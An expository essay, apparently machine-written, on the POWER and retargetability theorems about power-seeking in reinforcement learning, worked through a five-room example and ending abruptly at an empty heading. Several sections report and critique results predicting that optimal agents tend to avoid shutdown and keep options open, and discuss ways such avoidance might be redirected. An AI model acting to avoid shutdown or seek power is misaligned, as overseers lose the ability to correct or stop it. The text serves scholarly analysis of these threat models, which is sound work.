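# How the choice of training goals and rewards determines which states look broadly valuable

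## Value functions, goals and averages over goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Its central tool is the value function, which gives the reward the agent can expect to collect from each situation. A value function is usually defined for one task, but some situations are good starting points whatever the task turns out to be. For example, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) point out in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that money helps with many goals and that a person under physical restraint can pursue very few.

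In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that certain things raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that something would help with many goals from the claim that agents will actually pursue it. For example, money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad does not plan to rob a bank. Calling a state broadly valuable makes only the claim about usefulness, and that claim is incomplete until someone specifies which goals count and how much each counts. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes a related criticism of the formal literature, arguing that a result that assumes a lot about an agent's final goals can lend only limited support to a thesis about a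 wide range of goals.

In a small example, an agent in a building stands at a fork, F. One way leads to a hub, L, with doors to rooms a, b and c. The other leads to a hub, R, with doors to rooms d and e. The agent cannot turn back or linger in a hub, and once it enters a room it stays there. Which hub is better depends on what the agent might want, and the floor plan does not determine that. L looks better because it leaves more rooms open to the agent.

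### States, policies and optimal value

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out in textbook form. A state is a full description of the agent's situation; the building has eight of them, namely the fork, the two hubs and the five rooms. An action is a choice open to the agent in a state, and the state and action together fix the next state, or at least the probabilities of the possible next states. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. A reward function, written r, attaches a number to each state. (Murphy lets the reward depend on the action as well, which makes no difference here.)

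The agent adds up its rewards, counting a reward that arrives t steps from now at γ^t times its face value. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. According to Murphy, discounting keeps the sum finite when the agent runs forever and favours earlier rewards. With γ at 0.99, for example, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onward. The optimal value of a state is the highest value that any policy can achieve there for a given reward function.

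Suppose room b gives a reward of 1 on every step, everything else gives 0, and γ is 0.9. From L, the agent walks into b and collects 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ..., which sums to 9. From F it arrives one step later, so the optimal value is 8.1. From R the optimal value is 0, because no policy gets from R to b. These figures follow the convention of Turner and colleagues, under which a state with no exit keeps giving its reward. Under Murphy's convention, only the step of arrival in an absorbing state can give a reward. In this building, the choice of convention multiplies the rooms' contribution to the value by a constant.

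### A goal as a reward at one state

The reward function in that example is positive at one state and zero everywhere else, which is the usual way to express a goal like "get to b" as a reward. The goal-conditioned value V(s, g) is the expected success of an agent that starts in state s and is told to reach goal g. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) proposed learning these values with a single function that takes both the state and the goal as inputs. In one version of their method, they lay the values out in a table, with a row for each state and a column for each goal, and train a network to fill in the values for combinations the agent has never met.

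The meaning of V(s, g) varies slightly with how the reward is defined. *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Schroecker and Isbell, 2020) sets the reward at the goal to 1 − γ, which makes the value equal the discounted probability of being at the goal. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) gives both this interpretation and another common one, in which the value measures how many steps away the goal is. "Reaching" a goal can also mean staying at it, hitting it at an exact time, or getting there before a deadline. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) proves that these can require different policies in the same environment. This distinction doesn't matter in the building, because it has no randomness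 and anyone who enters a room stays there. From either hub, a goal room is either reachable or not, so V(s, g) is a success rate of 1 or 0.

### Where a prior comes in

Considering many goals at once requires weights on them. A prior provides these weights as a probability distribution over goals or reward functions. Three bodies of work use priors for rather different purposes.

In the theorems about power, the prior expresses an observer's uncertainty about the reward function, and the agent need not train on it or know about it. Turner and colleagues suppose that the observer knows the environment but not which reward function the agent will optimise, and they work out what the best behaviour tends to look like across the possible reward functions. Their measure, POWER, is a rescaled average over such a prior. Thorstad restates the same quantity as an expectation over credences about rewards.

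In goal-conditioned training, the program includes a prior over goals. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes a set-up in which each episode starts by sampling a starting state and a goal, and the goal stays fixed until the episode ends. Whoever writes the sampling rule chooses the prior, even if they don't think of it that way. For testing, Modirshanechi and colleagues use the simplest prior, in which every state is a possible goal and all are equally likely.

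Zero-shot reinforcement learning trains an agent without a fixed set of goals. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, want an agent that first learns its environment without any task reward and can then immediately act well on any reward function it is given. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, define the objective as expected return over a distribution of test tasks that the agent does not know during training. Goal-conditioned learning is the special case in which each task is a goal state. Because the test distribution is unknown, Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly*, trains the agent using an explicit prior over tasks instead. Candidate priors range from independent random rewards at every state to a reward at one random state.

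So the prior can be a belief about an agent, a sampling rule, or a guess about future users. The quantity that connects them is the average optimal value, which is the mean, over the prior, of the best return achievable from a state:

$$\bar{V}(s) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{r \sim \text{prior}}\left[\,\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{r}(s)\,\right]$$

Here π ranges over policies. The maximum is inside the average, so the agent learns the reward function first and then picks a policy for it. If the order were reversed, the agent would have to commit to one policy before the reward function was drawn. The advantage of having many doors can then disappear entirely, because the agent can no longer choose the right door for each reward function.

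When the reward functions are goals, the average optimal value of a state s is the score that Modirshanechi and colleagues give to a perfect goal-reaching agent in s. The average is less directly related to zero-shot training, because Ollivier's objective scores the policies the agent actually has. A practical agent must compress each task into a short list of numbers, so it will treat some different reward functions as the same. With unlimited memory, the agent could store an optimal policy for every reward function, and its score would equal the average optimal value of its starting states. That average is therefore an upper bound on the score of any real agent.

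### Two averages for the same building

The worked illustrations by Turner and colleagues use a prior in which each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. An agent in L can move to the best of three rooms, while an agent in R can move to the better of two. The chance that all n draws fall below x is x^n, so the mean of the largest is n/(n + 1). The average value is therefore 1/2 for a single room, 2/3 for the better of two and 3/4 for the best of three.

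The hubs' own rewards average 1/2 each and cancel in the comparison. In full, with rooms that go on paying, the average optimal value of L is

$$\bar{V}(L) \;=\; \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{3}{4}$$

and R has the same expression with 2/3 in place of 3/4. At γ = 0.9 that gives 7.25 for L and 6.5 for R. L wins at every discount factor above zero, though not by much, and not for every reward function. The best of the five rooms is equally likely to be any of them, so in two draws out of five it lies behind R. If the agent had to choose its room blind, every room would be worth 1/2 and the hubs would tie. L's whole advantage comes from choosing after the rewards are known.

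Now suppose the goal is a single room, and each of the five rooms has prior probability 1/5. The table gives the undiscounted goal-conditioned values, and the last column averages each row.

| Start | Goal a | Goal b | Goal c | Goal d | Goal e | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3/5 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 |
| Room a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/5 |

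L scores higher than R again, this time by 50%, whereas under uniform rewards the best room behind L was worth only an eighth more on average than the best behind R. The gap is wider because an agent that can't reach the best room now gets nothing. When every room has some reward, a second choice is usually decent, so extra doors bring diminishing returns: the second room adds 1/6 to the expected best reward and the third adds only 1/12. When only one room has a reward, each extra door adds a full 1/5. The value of an extra door therefore differs between the two priors, even though both are symmetric across the rooms.

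(Making every state a possible goal, as Modirshanechi and colleagues do, changes the fractions and not the order. With eight equally likely goals L scores 3/8 and R scores 2/8, because neither hub can get to the fork or the other hub, and an agent that must leave its own hub cannot come back to it.)

Under a one-goal prior, a hub's average is the total probability of the goals that lie behind it. L therefore beats R exactly when a, b and c together have more than half of the probability, and having three doors doesn't guarantee that. If the prior always draws d, L averages 0 and R averages 1. R can also win under a less extreme prior. If the other four rooms share the remaining probability equally, R beats L whenever d's probability is more than a third. The reversal can also happen without a one-goal prior. If d's reward is fixed at 1 and the other four rooms keep their uniform rewards,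 the best room from R is always worth 1, while the best room from L is worth 3/4 on average.

Turner and colleagues make the same observation about their own measure, POWER. In their example environment, a prior that rewards only a terminal state, which the agent can never leave, gives that state the highest possible POWER. The calculations for the five-room building all used the same doors. The doors determine which rewards an agent can reach from each hub, and the prior determines what those rewards are likely to be, so any ranking of L and R depends on both.

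## What the POWER theorems prove for most reward distributions

The ranking of L and R changes with the prior, so the hub with more doors is not worth more under every prior. Turner and colleagues prove the weaker result that when any prior's rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, the state with more options ranks higher in at least as many of the shuffled versions as it ranks lower in.

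### The POWER formula

Turner and colleagues see two problems with average optimal value as a measure of what an agent can do from a state. It includes the reward of the starting state, which the agent gets whatever it does, and it tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1. POWER removes both:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) \;=\; \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{r \sim \text{prior}}\left[\,V^*_r(s) - r(s)\,\right]$$

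Here V*_r(s) is the optimal value of s for the reward function r. Subtracting r(s) removes the starting reward. The rewards after 1, 2, 3, ... steps have weights γ, γ², γ³, ..., which add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes the weights add up to 1. POWER is therefore the average optimal value expressed as a reward per future step, with earlier steps counting for more.

With independent uniform rewards and γ = 0.9, L had an average optimal value of 7.25. Subtracting the hub's own average reward of 0.5 leaves 6.75, and dividing by 9 gives a POWER of 0.75, which is the expected highest reward among three rooms. R has a POWER of 2/3, and a single room has 1/2. These three POWER values are the same at every discount factor because the agent is in its final room from the next step onward.

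The fork's POWER depends on γ. When γ is close to 0, only the next step matters, and the agent can choose between two hubs, so F's POWER is about 2/3, which is less than L's. When γ is close to 1, only the final room matters, and all five are reachable from F, so its POWER is about 5/6. Changing only the discount factor can therefore change which of two states has more POWER.

L's lead over R also depends on the agent being unable to go back. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of the rewards. The gap between L and R is 1/12, or about 0.083. If the agent could move between them in one step in either direction, the gap could be at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

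POWER is still "sensitive to choice of distribution", as the paper's terminal-state example showed. If the reward is always 1 at d and 0 elsewhere, d and R have a POWER of 1, F has γ, and L has 0. Turner and colleagues then ask in what sense a dead end still has "less POWER" than a state with more options.

### Copying one state's options into another's

Their answer starts by describing the agent's options without rewards. For each policy, they list the discounted time the agent spends in each state and call this list a visit distribution. An agent that starts in R and enters d has a visit distribution with 1 for R, γ/(1 − γ) for d and 0 for the other six states. The policy's value is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the reward of its state. R has two visit distributions, L has three, and a room has one.

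Some options are never strictly better than all the alternatives. In the paper's example environment, the agent can alternate forever between two states or stay in either one. Staying in the better state is always at least as good as alternating. Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution non-dominated if it is strictly better than all the alternatives for at least one reward function and discount factor. Both hubs in the building have only non-dominated options.

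Swapping the labels L and R, a and d, and b and e, while leaving F and c alone, turns R's two options ("go to d" and "go to e") into two of L's options ("go to a" and "go to b"). In the paper's terms, L's options contain a copy of R's. L also has an option outside the copy, "go to c". The definition requires that applying the relabelling twice restores the original labels, as these swaps do.

The same swap can act on a prior. Suppose that under some prior R has more POWER than L. Give a and b the rewards that d and e had, and the other way round. R now leads to the rewards that used to be in a and b. Those were only part of what L offered, so R's new POWER is at most L's old POWER. L now leads to everything R used to offer, plus c, so its new POWER is at least R's old POWER. Since R was ahead before the swap, L must be ahead after it:

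$$R_{\text{after}} \;\le\; L_{\text{before}} \;<\; R_{\text{before}} \;\le\; L_{\text{after}}$$

The swap never sends two different priors to the same one, so every prior that favours R has its own partner that favours L. Both belong to the same orbit, which is the set of all priors obtained by permuting one prior's rewards among the states. The priors favouring R therefore can't outnumber those favouring L in any orbit. The reverse doesn't follow, because a prior may favour L because of c, and then the swap need not put R ahead.

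Turner and colleagues turn this into a relation they call "most". One quantity is at least as large as another for most priors if, in every orbit, the first is strictly larger at least as often as it is strictly smaller. They compare this to a vote among the members of the orbit, in which ties count for neither side. An even split satisfies the definition, so "most" here does not require a majority.

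An IID prior treats all states alike, so permuting the states doesn't change it and its orbit has only one member. The result about most of the orbit then becomes an ordinary inequality. L has more POWER than R under every IID prior with a continuous, bounded reward distribution, such as the uniform distribution. The theorems also cover individual reward functions, because a prior that puts all its weight on one reward function has an orbit too.

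### What the theorems assume

Proposition 6.6 in the paper generalizes the argument about L and R. If the visit distributions available from a state s contain a copy of the non-dominated ones available from s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most bounded priors (those whose rewards stay within finite limits) at every discount factor from 0 to 1. If s also has a non-dominated option outside the copy, the reverse statement is false at every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. L and R meet both conditions.

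Proposition 6.9 makes the same kind of comparison for actions. It implies that heading for L at the fork tends to lead to more POWER and tends to be optimal.

The copy has to match step by step, so a small change to the environment can break it. Suppose the agent must spend one step in a lobby between L and its rooms before it picks a door. No relabelling turns "in d from the next step onward" into "one step in the lobby, then a", so Proposition 6.6 no longer applies. With uniform rewards, L's POWER is now 1/2 + γ/4 and R's is 2/3, so L has more POWER only when γ is above 2/3. When γ is below 2/3, the agent does better on average from R, even though R has fewer rooms.

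Proposition 6.12 avoids the problem by setting γ to 1, where delays on the way no longer matter. It replaces visit distributions with recurrent state distributions, which record the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state. L can produce three of these, one for each room, and R can produce two, with or without the lobby. If the recurrent state distributions of s contain a copy of the non-dominated ones of s′, then s has at least as much POWER at γ = 1 for most bounded priors. Again, the reverse statement is false if s has a non-dominated distribution outside that copy. POWER varies continuously with γ, so under any prior that gives s strictly more POWER at γ = 1, s also has more for discount factors close enough to 1. How close depends on the case, and in the lobby example any γ above 2/3 is enough.

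Corollary 6.14 applies to agents that maximise their average reward per step over the long run and can reach at least two different states where they can stay for good. For any such state x, under most priors, ending up somewhere other than x is at least as likely to be optimal as staying in x. If there is a third such state, the reverse statement is false.

Turner and colleagues apply the corollary to shutdown, which designers often represent as a terminal state. An agent that enters a terminal state stays there, so an agent that tends not to end up in one must also tend not to enter it. In Pac-Man, for example, an immediate death leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of long-run outcomes open.

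The corollary doesn't depend on what happens in x, though. In the building, it holds for each of the five rooms, even though the agent has to end up in one of them. It compares one outcome with all the others combined, and the best outcome is usually among the others because there are more of them.

These results also compare only two things at a time. According to a footnote in the paper, several pairwise inequalities can each hold for most priors without most priors satisfying all of them together. For example, suppose the goal in the building is a single room, with five possible choices. R ranks above room a for two of those goals, below it for one, and level with it for two. L ranks above R for three goals and below it for two. But the full ranking of L above R above room a holds for only two goals, b and c, even if ties count as agreement.

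### Nine priors out of ten

Now suppose that each goal assigns a reward of 1 to a single room, and that the prior gives rooms a, b and c a probability of 0.1 each and rooms d and e a probability of 0.35 each. Adding the probabilities of the rooms behind each hub gives L a POWER of 0.3 and R a POWER of 0.7.

There are ten ways to choose which two of the five rooms get the probability of 0.35, so this prior has ten versions that differ only in that choice.

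| Where the two likely goals are | Number of priors | POWER of L | POWER of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both behind L | 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| One behind each hub | 6 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Both behind R | 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

L wins in nine of the ten. The exception is the prior we started with.

The theorem guarantees only that L wins under at least as many of the permuted priors as R, not that it wins under nine out of ten. If the prior puts all its probability on one room, permuting the rooms gives five priors, and L wins under three. The fraction also depends on which permutations count. Turner and colleagues permute all the states, which in the building include the fork and the two hubs, and probability placed on those three states helps neither hub. The lopsided prior then has 560 versions. L wins under 330, R wins under 170, and 60 are ties. L's share of the orbit falls from 90% to 59%, although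 neither the building nor the original prior has changed.

These fractions don't help someone who knows the prior. A programmer who trains an agent on goals with probabilities 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.35 and 0.35 can add them up and see that R has more POWER, even though the nine other priors would favour L. The fractions are useful when someone knows the five probabilities but not which room has which. If every assignment is equally likely, the chance that L has more POWER is nine in ten.

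Turner and colleagues address this in a footnote. Counting votes, or saying "most", gives every member of the orbit equal weight (the counting measure), but in practice people may be more likely to specify some members than others. Equal weighting is therefore an assumption about which rewards are likely, on top of the original prior. Training priors can be uneven, for example because some goals appear more often in the data. The paper's discussion section adds that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which is also information about which members of the orbit they will choose. Turner and colleagues suspect that reward functions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may still be hard to specify. This is a claim about what designers can do, which the theorems don't establish.

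### High average value and being the best choice

A state can have a high average value without being the best choice for many goals. The optimality probability of an action is the share of the prior for which some optimal policy takes that action. It doesn't depend on how much value would be lost by choosing a different action.

In the earlier example with five equally likely goals, L averaged 3/5 and R averaged 2/5. If the reward for d rises from 1 to 10, L still averages 3/5, but R averages (10 + 1)/5, or 11/5, which gives R more than three times L's POWER. Going to L is still the right first move for a, b and c, which make up 3/5 of the goals, so its optimality probability is still 3/5.

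Permuting the rooms gives an orbit of five versions of this prior, one for each room that could have the reward of 10. L has more POWER in the three versions where that room is behind L, but it has the higher optimality probability in all five.

Turner and colleagues describe optimality probability as a kind of median and POWER as a mean, and they prove that more of one doesn't imply more of the other. Their counterexample uses independent uniform rewards, so unequal stakes can't explain the result. One action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. From the first state, the agent can reach every long-run outcome worth having from the second, plus others. But the action leading to the first state has only a 1/3 probability of being optimal, compared with 2/3 for the other action. For most reward functions, the agent has no use for the extra outcomes,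 so going to the better-connected state is a detour.

The two measures agree more often at a fork like F, where the two sides lead to separate outcomes. If one side's long-run outcomes contain a copy of the other's, then at γ = 1 the larger side tends to have more POWER and to be the optimal choice. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions. Both tendencies hold for most priors in an orbit, but for a particular prior the measures can disagree even at such a fork, as they do when d is worth 10.

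The distinction matters because "broadly valuable" refers to the average. A programmer who multiplies the reward for one goal by 10 can change which hub has the higher average without changing the best first move for any goal.

### Larger fractions

The original theorems guarantee only that, in each orbit, at least as many priors favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove stronger bounds in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* by using several swaps at once. Suppose the larger set contains n separate copies of the smaller one. Each prior that favours the smaller set then has n partners that favour the larger set, and no two of these priors share a partner. Priors that favour the larger set therefore outnumber those that favour the smaller one by at least n to 1, so at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit either favours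 the larger set or is tied.

They apply this to the earlier paper's example environment, which has four states where the agent can stay for good, including the terminal state. The terminal state can swap rewards with each of the other three, so n is 3. For at least three-quarters of the orbit of every reward function, an agent that maximises average reward does at least as well by avoiding the terminal state. The earlier paper guaranteed this for only half. In the building, the same argument gives at least four-fifths for avoiding any one room, because there are four others to swap it with.

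The method works less well for L against R. The three rooms behind L contain one separate copy of the two rooms behind R, with one room left over, so n is 1 and the guarantee is still a half. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that three options against two should give a ratio of 3 to 2, or three-fifths of the orbit, but they don't prove it. For a single reward function with five different room rewards, each room is best in one-fifth of the permutations, so L is the better side in exactly three-fifths of them. The conjecture also covers arbitrary priors and more complicated sets of options.

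### Agents that are not optimal

The first paper's main theorems assume that the agent acts optimally, which trained agents rarely do. Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a property they call retargetability. A decision procedure takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and produces a probability for each outcome. The procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if some fixed permutation turns every parameter that makes it favour A into one that makes it favour B. The matching argument requires only this property. If there are n such permutations and their results never coincide, the parameters that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least n to 1.

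The paper covers many retargetable procedures, including maximising expected utility, minimising it, drawing k outcomes at random and taking the best, and satisficing, which means choosing at random among outcomes above a threshold. The guarantee can be weak in individual cases. In one example, Pac-Man can end up with a ghost, a cherry or an apple, and a reward function assigns them 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 always gets fruit under two of the six orders, and is equally likely to get fruit or the ghost under the other four. A procedure that always picks the ghost isn't retargetable.

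The list also includes Boltzmann-rational agents, which choose each outcome with a probability proportional to the exponential of its utility divided by a "temperature", so higher temperatures make the choice more random. Suppose such an agent chooses among the five rooms, where d has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. At a temperature of 1, it ends up behind R 55% of the time. At a temperature of 2, that falls to 47%, so the agent ends up behind L more often than behind R, even though the only reward is behind R. L's advantage comes from having more rooms, not from the agent's goal. An agent that picks each room with equal probability ends up behind L 60% of the time, whatever the rewards are.

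A tendency to choose L is therefore weaker evidence of L's usefulness for many goals than it seems. The tendency also depends on whether the agent's goal or its action is random. An agent that picks a random door at the fork goes to L only half the time. Turner and Tadepalli make the same distinction by comparing a driver who turns the steering wheel at random with one who drives to a random destination.

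The earlier paper includes a version of POWER that doesn't assume optimal play. It averages the return of the best policies the agent knows. If an agent in the building has found only one of the three rooms behind L but both rooms behind R, then with uniform rewards L is worth 1/2 to it and R 2/3. Turner and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a state has two valuable exits among an astronomical number of useless actions. Ordinary POWER counts both exits, but an agent that explores by trial and error will almost certainly never find either one.

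Exploration matters for retargetability in the same way. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player needs a key to leave the first room. Turner and Tadepalli consider reward functions that give rewards for items such as keys, swords and torches. They infer that changing these rewards doesn't change what a trained agent does if it was trained with DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015. DQN had scored zero on the game, so it never got the key, and it would experience the same rewards during training whatever the reward for a sword. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores far better, can find the other items, so changing their rewards can change where it goes. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, and that the tendencies in the theorems will then appear in trained agents.

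Retargetability still counts parameters without weighting them by likelihood, but the definition lets the user restrict the set of parameters. The permuted versions must then belong to that set too. If a programmer would only use priors that give d and e a probability of 0.35 each and the other rooms 0.1 each, this restriction excludes nine of the ten versions in the table, and the remaining one favours R.

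## How the description of states and rewards changes the result

Whoever models the environment decides what counts as a state, and the contents of an orbit depend on that choice. One model of a machine might record only what the machine is doing now, while another also records how it got there. Which states have more POWER can differ between the two models.

### Recording the agent's actions

A machine has a lamp and two buttons, A and B. If the agent presses A first, the machine switches off for good, the lamp stays dark, and a second press does nothing. If it presses B first, the machine stays on, and a second press turns the lamp red (A) or green (B). If a state records only what the machine is doing, staying on leaves two final states to choose from and switching off leaves one. With independent uniform rewards, the POWER is then 2/3 for on and 1/2 for off.

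The state can also include a log of every button press. An agent that has switched the machine off can still press A or B. The lamp is dark either way, but with the log, "dark after AA" and "dark after AB" are different states with separate rewards. The possible histories form a tree in which the start splits into A and B, A splits into AA and AB, and B splits into BA and BB. The two halves have the same shape, so on and off both have a POWER of 2/3.

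If the log never ends, every state has two successors, and all states have equal POWER under any IID prior. If the log stops after a fixed number of presses, only states at the same depth have equal POWER, but both choices at any state lead to the same depth, so neither leads to more POWER than the other.

The same thing happens in the five-room building. Suppose each hub has six buttons, two for each of L's rooms and three for each of R's. If the state records which button the agent pressed, each hub leads to six different states. Both hubs then have a POWER of 6/7, up from 3/4 for L and 2/3 for R.

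Critics of POWER argue that a realistic model may contain a log like this even though nobody would add one on purpose. A state that lists the position of every atom preserves traces of past actions, so two different sequences of actions hardly ever end in the same state. The state of a sales chatbot might be the full text of the conversation, including messages it sends after the customer has closed the window. The critics think an irrelevant record should not change what is useful to an agent.

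Turner replies that the choice of states also determines which reward functions are possible. Once the log is part of the state, an IID prior mostly produces reward functions that depend on the log, such as one that rewards pressing A twice on a dead machine. Goals like that give the agent no general reason to keep the machine on. Carrying the original prior over to the new model means giving AA and AB the same reward, because the lamp is dark in both. The four histories then no longer have independent rewards, and POWER goes back to 2/3 for on and 1/2 for off.

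Turner also doubts that ordinary traces work like the log. A security camera records what the agent does, but an agent that is off can't affect the recording, whereas the log records its choices even then. The critics respond that a robot locked in a box can still move around and leave traces inside, though it is effectively switched off for everyone outside. That seems a fair counterexample. Both sides agree on the calculation but dispute whether an IID prior over a very detailed list of states represents a wide range of goals. It is hard to see why it would, since almost all of those goals concern details that no designer or user has in mind.

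A more detailed record can also strengthen the case for staying on. Suppose the agent gets ten more presses after the first, and each one sets the lamp to red or green if the machine is on. If no two outcomes have the same reward, the share of permutations that favour staying on depends on what the reward is attached to:

| What the reward depends on | Outcomes if off | Outcomes if on | Share favouring on |
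|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp's final colour | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| The sequence of colours shown | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024/1,025 |
| The sequence of buttons pressed | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1/2 |

Turner found the same pattern in a similar environment where the agent flips pixels on a screen. The tendency to stay alive was moderate for rewards on states, extremely strong for goals about whole histories of observations, and absent for goals about histories that include the agent's actions.

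### Splitting one state into many

Thorstad's "Dreamland problem" changes the number of states in another way, by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options available elsewhere, and the theorem that favoured avoiding shutdown now favours entering Dreamland. The designers could make Dreamland's states harmless internal activities, such as counting sheep.

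A carpenter could get the same effect in the building by dividing room d into three cubicles. R then leads to four rooms, and with independent uniform rewards its POWER rises from 2/3 to 4/5, above L's 3/4. But if the agent doesn't care which cubicle it is in, all three should have the same reward, and R's POWER returns to 2/3.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, then designers have an easy fix for shutdown avoidance. If agents would see that the states in Dreamland are similar and value them similarly, then the number of states is weak evidence of what agents will do, and we can't use it to predict that they will avoid shutdown.

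The second half of the dilemma is a little too strong. An agent that treats the cubicles as one room still has five distinct rooms to choose from, three of them behind L. A counting argument can use distinct outcomes instead of states. But someone then has to specify which differences the agent cares about, and the floor plan doesn't contain that information.

### Rewards built from features

Designers rarely choose a separate reward for every state. In Pac-Man, for example, points depend on things like the dots eaten. A common way to model this is to describe each state s by a list of features φ(s) and make the reward a weighted sum of them, r(s) = w · φ(s). Some zero-shot methods train on random choices of the weights w. With rewards of this form, the permutation argument has to shuffle the feature weights, because shuffling the rewards of individual states could produce a reward function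 that no choice of weights can express.

Turner's example is a small gridworld with two final squares to the left and three to the right. If each square has its own reward, the theorem guarantees only that at least half of the permutations favour going right or are tied. If the reward instead depends only on the shape drawn on the square, and the left has only triangles while the right has a circle and a star, the guarantee rises to at least two-thirds, because the triangle's weight can be swapped with either the circle's or the star's.

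We can reproduce this in the building by hanging a triangle in d and e, a circle in a, and a star in b and c. R now offers one shape and L offers two. With independent uniform weights, POWER falls to 1/2 for R and 2/3 for L, but L's lead doubles from 1/12 to 1/6. L is the better side for two-thirds of the permutations of any three different weights.

Other decorations remove or reverse L's lead. With circles in all of L's rooms and triangles in both of R's, each hub leads to only one shape, and both have a POWER of 1/2. If a, b and c have circles, d has a triangle and e has a star, R has the higher POWER, 2/3 to 1/2. Turner mentions a more extreme case in which the features record only whether the agent is alive. Permuting the two weights then favours survival and death equally often, even if giving every state its own reward would favour survival by 1,000 to 1 or more.

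Sometimes no permutation of the weights changes which way the agent goes. In another of Turner's gridworlds, the features are the agent's horizontal and vertical coordinates. The left path goes through (−1, 0) to (−1, −1), and the right path goes through (1, 0) to (1, 1). If both weights are negative, the agent goes left, and swapping them doesn't change this because both are still negative. A prior that made positive and negative weights equally likely would balance the two directions, but that is an extra assumption about signs. The original argument carries over only if swapping states and then reading off their features gives the same result as reading off the features and then swapping them.

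The signs of the weights matter in larger games too. Turner considers an agent playing the strategy game StarCraft II, with a reward that is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If any weight is positive, a capable agent has a reason to gather resources and stay in the game. If all the weights are negative, it learns to throw its resources away, and then it doesn't matter to it whether it loses. So the theorem's relevance depends on which weights a designer might plausibly choose, and for most games it would be strange to make them all negative.

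### Preferring simple reward functions

A simplicity prior gives simpler reward functions more weight, instead of weighting every reward function in an orbit equally. Each reward function's weight is proportional to 2^−k, where k is the length in bits of its shortest description.

Suppose the goal is to reach a single room. "Reach d" takes one bit to describe and every other goal takes three, so d has probability 1/2 and the other rooms have 1/8 each. L's POWER is 3/8 and R's is 5/8, although three of the five permuted versions of this prior favour L.

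In an online exchange about the theorems, one defender argued that a simplicity prior would change the numbers but not the conclusion. For every reward function that favours the smaller set of options, permuting it gives N others that favour the larger set. A short program can describe each of these by applying a permutation to the original function, which seemed to add only a small constant number of bits, c, to the description.

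A critic pointed out that the program must also specify which of the N permutations to apply, and this takes about log₂ N further bits. The combined weight of the N functions is then guaranteed to be only

$$N \cdot 2^{-(k + c + \log_2 N)} \;=\; 2^{-(k+c)}$$

so having more permutations doesn't help. Nor is c small. The program has to work out which permutations qualify, so it must contain a description of the environment. The critic estimated that this takes well over 100 bits even for a very simple environment. The guaranteed weight of all N functions together is therefore less than 2^−100 times the weight of the original, and the defender retracted the claim.

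The retraction removes a proof but doesn't establish the opposite conclusion, because many permuted functions have short descriptions of their own. "Reach a", for example, can be described directly, without starting from "reach d" and adding a swap. Turner argues that POWER accepts any prior, so anyone who believes in a simplicity prior can put it into the formula. That is true, but the answer then depends on the description lengths, which vary with the language. For example, L's POWER is 3/4 in a language that has the one-bit description for a instead of d.

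### Does "most" assume the conclusion?

Another critic argues that the orbit definition comes close to assuming the thesis it is used to prove. For this critic, a claim holds "for most priors" if some broad and reasonable distribution over priors gives it a probability above one half. The orbit definition instead compares a prior only with its own permutations, and it permutes the states without regard to how the environment connects them.

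The critic's alternative is difficult to carry out because the space of all priors has no uniform distribution. The critic tried two substitutes. One produced only priors that each put all their weight on a single reward function. The other used a Dirichlet process, a standard method for drawing random probability distributions, centred on the uniform prior over rewards. Both led back to calculations with the uniform prior.

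The charge of circularity seems overstated. The swap that turns every prior favouring R into a partner favouring L can also be applied to a distribution over priors. If that distribution stays the same when the rooms trade places, L is at least as likely as R to have more POWER, so the theorem does support a claim about the whole space of priors. Someone with grounds to expect goals involving d has no reason to accept that condition.

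### Goals that fit the training

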